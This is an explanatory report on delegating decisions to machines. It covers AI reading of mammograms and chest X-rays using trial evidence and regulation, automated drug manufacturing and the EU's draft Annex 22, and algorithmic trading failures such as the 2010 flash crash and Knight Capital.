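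A machine that is worse than a surgeon could save lives where there is no surgeon. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with blood pressing on the brain would die without an operation, 25 per cent after an operation by a machine, and 10 per cent after one by a surgeon. In a remote hospital that couldn't get patients to a surgeon in time, the machine would save 35 lives per 100 patients. In a hospital with a surgeon available, 15 more patients per 100 would die if the machine operated instead.

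A remote surgeon could also share the work with a robot. The surgeon could study the scans, choose the target and approve the plan over a network while the robot positioned the instrument. This could work because a delay of a few seconds would do little harm in those steps, but the same delay could be dangerous if a vessel started to bleed. Until machines can control bleeding reliably, the patient's hospital would need someone in the room who can, and should limit the robot to operations that this person could finish or make safe.

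## When can a machine read medical images on its own?

A machine can reasonably be the only reader of images it classes as clearly normal, if the hospital has measured how often those images show disease and keeps checking. Breast screening comes closest to meeting these conditions. Software doesn't change a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) by examining it, so a radiologist can still look at it afterwards, but if nobody does, a tumour the software missed may have time to grow.

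Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Software can join this process in four ways. The table shows what happens in each to one mammogram with a small, faint tumour.

| Arrangement | Who reads the mammogram | If the AI detects the tumour | If the AI misses it |
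|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Two radiologists, who see the AI's marks | The mark draws their attention to the tumour | Either may still find it, though automation bias makes this less likely |
| Second reader | One radiologist and the AI, separately | It goes to the consensus conference even if the radiologist missed the tumour | The radiologist is the only one who can find it |
| Sorter | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI's risk score | Two radiologists read it | One radiologist reads it |
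| Sole reader of some images | Radiologists, unless the AI classes it as normal | Radiologists read it | Nobody looks at it, and the woman gets a normal result |

The ScreenTrustCAD study tested the second-reader arrangement by having two radiologists and an AI program read the same mammograms. One radiologist and the AI together found 4 per cent more cancers than the two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 9) and recalled 4 per cent fewer women.

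### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI both to sort mammograms and to advise radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

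In a trial reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading with the support. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round.

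| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 12 per cent lower than the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This narrowly met the study's goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes higher rates.

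The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore wouldn't have come to light before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, yet finding them raises sensitivity just as much. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel views the extra detections favourably, because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

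At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with AI for most women, but it didn't test having AI read any mammogram without a radiologist.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM studied AI in ordinary practice at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compares 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI support with 201,079 for whom neither did.

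The software, from the Berlin company Vara, classifies a mammogram only when its confidence is high. It tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious, it displays an alert and marks the suspicious area only if the radiologist has judged the image to be normal. Radiologists saw this "safety net" alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

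After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). With AI support, they also recalled slightly fewer women, but that difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their list of cases. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the AI group contained too many easy cases. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the control group's before adjustment (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and lower afterwards (37.4 against 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, tried several other ways of correcting the bias and got similar results,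 but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

PRAIM had no data on interval cancers when it was published. More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which don't always become invasive. The follow-up should help show how many of these diagnoses benefited the women.

### What happens to the cancers that the AI clears?

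Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. An AI clears the 50,000 women with the lowest risk scores, including 12 (2 per cent) of the 600 with cancer. This saves 50,000 readings if one radiologist would otherwise have read each mammogram, or 100,000 if two would have.

The number of additional missed cancers depends on how many of those 12 the radiologists would also miss. If they would miss eight, leaving the images unread adds four missed cancers, or one for every 12,500 readings saved. If they would find all 12, it adds 12, or one for about every 4,200.

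In PRAIM, the software tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, slightly more than half of the total, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. Those 45 were 1.6 per cent of all the cancers the radiologists found, and they amount to about nine per 50,000 tagged mammograms. This rate suggests that radiologists would find about nine of the 12 cancers in the example and miss three.

Finding those nine cancers would mean recalling many women who don't have cancer. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, or 68 for each cancer found, compared with about seven across the whole study. In the example, they would recall about 585 women to find the nine cancers, and the other 576 would have a worrying wait and further tests.

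The tag itself may have made radiologists less likely to find these cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. The gap might be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers, or to the way radiologists chose their cases.

Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed, so the true share the AI misses is probably higher than 1.6 per cent. Some of those cancers may have been impossible to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 69 per cent of cases, even in hindsight.

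If radiologists also used the time saved to find one more in every 100 of the remaining 588 cancers, they would detect about six more, which would make up for most of the nine. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group and recalls 15 per cent lower. Detection would have stayed higher because the safety net and other effects of AI support outweighed the loss. This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as they did in the study, but a day spent only on difficult cases might tire them or change what they regard as normal.

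### Why advice can be wasted

AI that reads some images on its own could also help radiologists read the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and recommended whether to follow it up. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

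The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but didn't make those estimates more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

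Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. An ideal reader would set *b* and *d* to 1 and count only the AI evidence that their own reading didn't already include. The best-fitting model put *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

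Suppose 10 per cent of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30 per cent, and the AI gives 30 per cent because of the same shadow. The AI has added no information, so the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. A radiologist who treated the prediction as independent and gave it full weight would raise the estimate to 62 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate rises to about 40 per cent. Giving the AI little weight limits the error from double counting, but it wastes the prediction when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed.

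This is why Agarwal and colleagues favour assigning most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. The researchers calculated the best division of work for one abnormality, airspace opacity, with each human reading costing $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rose, the share assigned to radiologists levelled off at 51 per cent, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The calculation applies the same reasoning as the deferral rule, but uses measured human performance with and without the AI.

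The experiment has limits. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and the five specialists' opinion may sometimes have been wrong. The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. The result is also an average, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of real diagnoses of blood clots in the lungs, likewise found lasting differences in how radiologists worked with AI.

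The results seem to conflict with MASAI and PRAIM, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support. Software design may explain part of the difference, at least for PRAIM. Vara's program gave no prediction for uncertain cases, where the AI's predictions did harm in the experiment, and it showed alerts only after the radiologist had made an independent judgement.

### Chest X-rays that look normal

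Several groups have studied whether AI could report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the United Kingdom, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Studies report that software set to miss as little as possible detects over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays, but recognises only 28 to 67 per cent of normal ones as normal.

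Suppose 100 of every 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal. With those figures, the AI would report about 250 to 600 X-rays by itself, and at most about one of them would be abnormal. Radiologists would read the rest, including 300 to 650 normal ones that the AI had not cleared.

These percentages depend on what counts as normal. Old scarring may be unimportant in an elderly patient with lung disease, and some changes are expected after an operation. One study counted an X-ray as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, not even chronic changes, and put X-rays with minor findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". The definition affects how many X-rays the AI can clear and how many mistakes it appears to make.

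A chest X-ray also serves a broader purpose than a screening mammogram. Breast screening looks for one disease in women without symptoms, whereas a doctor may order a chest X-ray because a patient is ill for unknown reasons. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A program given only the image can read it correctly and still produce a report that falsely reassures the patient's doctor.

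### Measuring the error rate, and keeping it measured

Image reading suits gradual delegation because hospitals have many similar cases and can often learn later whether a reading was right. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and a cancer registry can identify women who were diagnosed after a normal result. Developers can also test a program on old images, or alongside radiologists, before it affects any patient. If a program reads 12 of 600 cancers as normal, its estimated miss rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3.2 per cent. Gathering evidence that precise for a surgical robot would take far longer.

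Confirmation is slow, however, and software changes much faster. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Vara updated its AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM. An update can also change what a score means. In a study of two versions of the program used in MASAI, the older one gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. After such an update, a programme that kept its old rule for deciding which mammograms get two readers would be applying it to a different system's scores.

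For many chest conditions, doctors never get later confirmation of the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues point out that doctors can establish whether a heart is enlarged only through imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. A hospital would therefore have to compare the AI's readings with those of radiologists, who may make the same errors.

A program's earlier error rate may not hold for new equipment or new groups of patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography program in England's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the program found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted. PRAIM covered only women aged 50 to 69,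 so its results may not apply to women of other ages. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which chest X-ray software was less sensitive for patients from minority ethnic groups.

It is harder still to check an AI on rare diseases, because even a large programme has few cases. A type of tumour that makes up 1 per cent of breast cancers would appear about six times among 600 cancers. Even if the AI flagged all six, it might still miss up to 39 per cent of such tumours.

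Once nobody reads the cleared images, a hospital also loses its usual way of noticing errors. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample. This would work fairly well for chest X-rays if one cleared image in a few hundred were abnormal, but poorly for mammograms. In the screening example, a sample of 2,500 from the 50,000 cleared mammograms would have a 54 per cent chance of containing none of the 12 cancers. A screening programme therefore also needs to track interval cancers and compare their rate with the rate under human reading.

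### What regulators allow in late 2026

The European Union has certified software to read some images alone. Oxipit's chest X-ray program was the first to get a class IIb CE mark for reporting X-rays with no abnormality, according to Nash and colleagues. The mark allows a company to sell a device in the EU, and IIb is the second-highest risk class. In September 2026, Vara announced the same class of certification for reporting clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, and claimed that its program was the first in breast screening worldwide to receive it. The company cites PRAIM as important evidence, but radiologists read every mammogram in that study, and the results for leaving some unread were calculated.

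Certification alone neither requires nor allows a screening programme to use the software this way. Vara acknowledges that any use depends on national guidelines, and during PRAIM, Germany's binding guideline required two radiologists to read each mammogram.

British law is stricter because its rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal there. Hospitals can still use AI to decide which X-rays to read first. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* reports that software at Kettering General Hospital flags possible lung cancers and the radiology team decides what to do, so some patients can have an X-ray and a CT scan in one visit.

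In the United States, the FDA has authorised at least one autonomous diagnostic program outside radiology. LumineticsCore looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and IntuitionLabs, a software company, describes it as the first of its kind. Recent FDA decisions on chest X-rays concern programs with more limited roles. One, cleared in September 2026, detects and marks suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Another drafts preliminary reports and has received a "breakthrough" designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That designation can speed up the FDA's review but doesn't allow the company to sell the program.

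Vara's certified system includes a form of run-time assurance. A monitor tracks changes in scanners and daily performance, and returns a site to full human reading if the measurements go outside set limits. This could catch a badly calibrated scanner within days. It would take much longer to reveal that the AI was clearing women who had a rare type of cancer, because they might not be diagnosed until their next screening.

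## How far can drug manufacturing run without human decisions?

A continuous production line can turn powder into tablets for hours without anyone deciding what it does next. People still write the specifications, investigate faults and decide whether each batch may go to patients. Most of the automated work needs little AI, because the instruments produce numerical data and engineers understand fairly well how powder moves through the equipment.

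### From powder to tablet

Drug makers have traditionally made tablets in batches, stopping after each stage to test the material before moving it to the next machine. On a continuous line, powder enters at one end while tablets leave at the other. A line producing 20 kg of 200 mg tablets an hour would make 100,000 tablets in that time.

| Step | What happens | What usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
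| Feeding | Feeders weigh the drug and the other powders as they release them | A controller that holds each flow at its set rate |
| Blending | Rotating blades mix the powders | A set speed, sometimes with predictive control of the feeders |
| In-line spectroscopy | A probe shines near-infrared light on the powder, and software computes the drug content from the reflected light | A formula fitted to earlier samples |
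| Compression | A press fills small moulds and squeezes the powder into tablets | A controller that adjusts the filling to hold the tablet weight |
| Diversion | A gate sends suspect material to waste | A rule based on the measurements |
| Batch release | Staff compare the records and test results with the specification | A person |

Engineers derive the spectroscopy formula from the light reflected by samples whose drug content a laboratory has measured. This is a modest form of machine learning, but the formula stays fixed while the line runs, and engineers can check it against new samples.

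The diversion rule has to allow for the blender, which delays and spreads out every disturbance. Suppose the powder entering the blender contains 20 per cent too much drug for two minutes. If the blender mixes perfectly and powder stays in it for four minutes on average, the excess in the powder leaving it after *t* minutes of the disturbance is 20 × (1 − e^(−*t*/4)) per cent. The excess passes a limit of 5 per cent after about 1.2 minutes, peaks at 7.9 per cent after two, and drops below the limit about 1.8 minutes later. The line makes about 0.9 kg of faulty material in the 2.7 minutes above the limit. Real powder doesn't mix perfectly and the probe makes errors, so a cautious rule might discard ten minutes of output, about 3.3 kg.

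Under ICH Q13, the international guideline on continuous manufacturing, companies should understand how disturbances travel through their line and use that knowledge to justify which material they divert. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted the guideline in 2022. It allows a company to define a batch by the quantity of material or by how long the line runs.

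### How predictive control chooses its next action

A simple controller reacts to the error it has just measured. Because the blender responds slowly, such a controller may keep increasing the drug feed after it has already done enough, and overshoot. Model predictive control avoids this by using a model of the line to predict the results of possible actions. It chooses the sequence of settings with the lowest cost, for example

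cost = Σ(*y* − *r*)² + *λ* Σ(Δ*u*)²

Here *y* is the predicted drug content at each step, *r* the target, and Δ*u* the change in the feeder setting. The weight *λ* discourages abrupt changes.

Suppose the feeder has been supplying 5 per cent too little drug, so the blend is at 95 per cent of its target. Each minute, the blend moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the feeder supplies. With *λ* = 0.01, three possible plans compare as follows:

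| Feeder setting over three minutes (% of target) | Predicted blend (% of target) | Cost of errors | Cost of changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 96.0, 96.8, 97.4 | 32.8 | 0.25 | 33.0 |
| 110, 110, 110 | 98.0, 100.4, 102.3 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 11.8 |
| 110, 105, 100 | 98.0, 99.4, 99.5 | 4.6 | 2.75 | 7.3 |

The third plan is the best because it corrects the blend quickly and then eases off. A real controller searches all permitted settings and rejects any plan that breaks a hard limit, such as the feeder's top speed. It applies only the first setting, 110, and takes a new measurement a minute later. If the blend has reached 97 per cent instead of the predicted 98, the controller plans again from 97 per cent.

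In Sifakis's terms, this controller does some planning, but it is much closer to automation than to autonomy, because engineers have fixed its goal and its model.

### Where AI comes in

When a process is too complicated for engineers to describe with equations, machine learning can model it instead. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international association of drug companies, gives the example of predicting how much antibody a biological process will yield. The industry calls such a model a digital twin. It can help to schedule production, where a bad prediction would waste time, or be part of the control system, where a bad prediction could spoil the product.

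The case for AI is clearer in visual inspection, since cracks and floating particles are as hard to define by rules as the edge of a tumour. Some countries require manufacturers to inspect every filled container of an injectable drug. According to IFPMA, manual inspection can create a bottleneck, and conventional image software rejects many good containers. Deep learning can reduce these false rejects. If software wrongly rejects 5 per cent of 100,000 good vials, staff have to reinspect 5,000. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent would reduce that to 1,000. But this is an improvement only if the software doesn't also pass more defective vials. IFPMA reports no measured rates of either error from a working plant, so its paper shows only what companies hope to gain.

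Fault prediction is a third use. A model might predict from a feeder's vibration and motor current that the feeder is about to clog. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary check, and after a missed fault the line would still measure flow, drug content and weight. A plant could therefore accept weaker evidence for this model than for one that inspects vials.

### Discarding is easier to delegate than releasing

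The 3.3 kg that the line discards in ten minutes is about 16,700 tablets. Suppose they cost 10 cents each to make, or $1,670 in total, and that releasing them would cause $10 million of harm if they were faulty. Discarding them is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about one in 6,000. The machine can therefore divert material even when a fault is unlikely, and nobody needs to approve each decision.

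Wrongly releasing a batch of tablets is much harder to undo than wrongly withholding one. The company can recall the tablets, but some patients may already have swallowed them. Staff can usually release a withheld batch the next day if further tests are good. A plant can therefore let a machine reject or hold material long before it lets one release a batch.

Needless diversion still wastes good tablets. A line that discards ten minutes of output every hour loses a sixth of its production, which could contribute to a shortage. Frequent diversion may also mean that something is wrong with the equipment, so people should investigate the cause even if the line discarded every faulty tablet.

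Real-time release testing lets a company release tablets sooner, because it judges their quality from data collected during production instead of waiting for a laboratory to test the finished tablets. For example, the company can calculate the amount of drug in a tablet from the tablet's weight and the drug content of the blend.

Frequent probe readings can be better evidence than a small laboratory sample. Suppose a fault lasts ten minutes in a ten-hour run, so it affects one tablet in 60. A random sample of 30 tablets has a 60 per cent chance of containing no faulty tablets ((59/60)³⁰ ≈ 0.60). A probe that takes a reading every few seconds has many chances to detect the fault.

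The system is vulnerable if control, diversion and release all depend on one probe. If the probe's readings drift 6 per cent too low, the controller will add drug until the readings look right. The diversion gate will stay shut and the release data will look normal, although every tablet contains too much drug. Occasional laboratory tests are therefore still useful, because their errors have a different source.

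ICH Q13 permits real-time release testing but doesn't require it, and people remain responsible when manufacturers use it. In the European Union, a professional known as a qualified person certifies each batch. In the United States, the manufacturer's quality control unit is ultimately responsible for the drug's quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) confirms that this holds for plants that use AI.

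### How the FDA rates a model's risk

Under that draft guidance, from January 2025, the manufacturer determines an AI model's risk by rating two factors independently and then combining them. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail for models with higher risk.

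The guidance applies this to a hypothetical injectable drug in vials that hold several doses. An AI system uses images to check how full every vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low. The FDA therefore rates the model's risk as medium.

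The sample justifies that rating for some errors better than for others. If the camera misjudges every vial by the same amount, measuring the sample should reveal the error. But if the AI passes one underfilled vial in every 10,000 and staff measure 50 vials from each batch, the sample has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing one. The AI is effectively the only check for isolated defects, so its influence there is high.

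If an AI model on the tablet line provided the only evidence for releasing a batch, its risk would be high because it would have high influence over a decision with serious consequences. Independent tests on each batch would lower that influence. The guidance doesn't cover AI that improves efficiency without affecting drug quality, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that only schedules feeder repairs.

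FDA's January 2025 draft guidance isn't binding, and the final version wouldn't be either. In 2026, the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the draft, and no final version seems to have replaced it.

### What Europe's draft Annex 22 would allow

The European Commission is taking a more restrictive approach. In July 2025, the Commission and PIC/S, an organisation through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate, published *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Read literally, it might even cover the formula in a tablet line's spectrometer, since engineers fit that formula to examples.

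| Kind of model | In critical uses | In other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Static, with the same output whenever the input is the same | Allowed, if it passes the required tests | Outside the annex |
| Adaptive, so that it keeps learning during use | Should not be used | Outside the annex |
| Probabilistic, so that the same input may give different outputs | Should not be used | Outside the annex |
| Generative AI, including large language models | Should not be used | Qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable |

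A permitted model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company that wants to replace its inspectors therefore has to measure how many defects they miss, which it may never have done. It must test the model on data not used to develop it, with enough examples of each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. When the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it output "undecided", a form of deferral.

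The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then define that person's responsibility and monitor their performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

Reviewing AI outputs one at a time can miss errors that only show up as a pattern across many outputs. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a European company that used AI to rate the seriousness of production incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. After a few months, a site-by-site review showed that one site had never received a high-risk rating. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the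 model didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated incidents as low or medium risk, including some that were high-risk.

Bhandari's account gives no error rates and doesn't name the company, but it describes a real deployment and fits the experimental evidence on how people review machine output. Annex 22 would have addressed the fault, because it lists geographical site among the characteristics that can define a subgroup for testing and requires companies to monitor whether new inputs still resemble those the model was tested for. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

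### When AI writes the specification

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter issued in April 2026, describes a more basic failure. Purolea, a small American manufacturer, had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequately reviewing them. It had also distributed drugs without first validating its process. The owner told inspectors she hadn't known that validation was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

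In Sifakis's terms, the company had delegated goal management, since a specification defines what counts as a good product. A perfect controller would not have helped if the specification was wrong. The plant had many other failings, including insects in the building and no microbial tests before release, so the case is weak evidence about well-run factories. But the FDA set a general condition that if the company resumes production and uses AI agents for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output.

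National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how thorough that review has to be. If reviewers could do less checking as a tool proved more reliable, companies would have a reason to improve their tools. Without a clear standard, staff who may be held responsible for violations have little reason to check less, however good the tool becomes.

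### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

The industry's main objection to Annex 22 is that it excludes whole classes of model. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, wants companies to be free to use any model they have rigorously evaluated and can justify by its risk. It also objects that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical without defining a "direct" effect on quality, and it prefers a graduated scale like the FDA's. It argues that having people review every output would discourage companies from using machine learning, and that automated monitors could instead send only unusual cases to experts. *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish research consortium LifeFactFuture, also opposes blanket bans.

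IFPMA calls the draft too prescriptive and worries that other countries may copy it, because EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance. But it also reports that most current manufacturing applications use locked models, so excluding adaptive models would affect future plans more than existing plants.

Adaptive models can learn to treat a gradual fault as normal. If wear in a feeder raised the drug content of tablets by 0.1 per cent a day, a model that keeps relearning what is normal from recent tablets might never raise an alarm, even though the content would be 5 per cent too high after 50 days. An adaptive model also keeps changing after engineers have tested it. However, a locked model can become less accurate as raw materials change. IFPMA mentions a compromise in which a company and regulators agree in advance on the criteria that an updated model must meet.

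Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that companies usually don't know what text a language model was trained on, so they can't prove that their test questions weren't in it. The model's explanations may not reflect how it produced an answer, and its probabilities don't measure whether the answer is true. Even if the ban were lifted, language models would therefore struggle to pass the draft's tests for use in critical work.

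European regulators are reconsidering the ban. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) told industry at a February 2026 meeting that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). On 30 June and 1 July, it held a workshop on how the annex might accommodate adaptive and generative models. The workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions EMA put to experts. Several concern invented data, wrong recommendations, and defects that are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models, whatever safeguards and human oversight a company adds.

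Annex 22 is still a draft in late 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027.

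## Which trading decisions should be left to machines?

Machines should choose the timing, size and price of individual orders, because people can't do this at the speed of an electronic market. People should decide what the firm is trying to achieve and how much it can afford to lose, and should build those limits into controls that block any order exceeding them. People and machines have to supervise the firm's positions (what it owns and owes) together.

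| Decision | Time available | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and risk limits | Days or longer | People, with help from models |
| Supervision of positions | Minutes | People investigate, but trading stops automatically at a limit |
| Execution of orders | Milliseconds or less | Machines, within the limits |

European law makes a similar distinction. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, separates algorithms that determine what to buy or sell from algorithms that determine how to carry out the trade. For example, a pension fund might take a week to decide to sell $50 million of shares. An execution algorithm could then split the sale into thousands of small orders over a day to avoid pushing the price down.

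In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Nobody could have approved them one by one, since a person taking one second per trade would have needed 46 days without a break. Individual checks might not have revealed the fault anyway, because the problem was the combined size of the trades, which averaged only about 100 shares each.

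### May 2010: a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the American futures and securities regulators investigated this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). They found that an investment company had started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion in total.

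The company chose an algorithm that was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the algorithm tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it tries to sell 4,500, even though no new investors want to buy. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but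 increased their holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, but nobody can tell from one event what would have happened without the pause. The algorithm was only part of the cause, since it accounted for less than half of the net selling by longer-term investors during the fall.

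The algorithm did what its users had told it to do. Their mistake was to let it ignore the price in a nervous market.

Trading firms' safeguards then contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically so that people could assess the situation. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only some shares. Others stopped trading altogether. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. A fallback that is safe for one firm can therefore harm the market if many firms use it at once.

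### August 2012: 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight's failure began with an ordinary software update, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and on the eighth server the switch still activated that function. The function was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and it hadn't tested the function again.

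On 1 August, the server kept sending orders to the market for 212 customer orders after it had filled them. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. The losses probably didn't build up evenly, and some may have come later, when Knight got rid of the shares.

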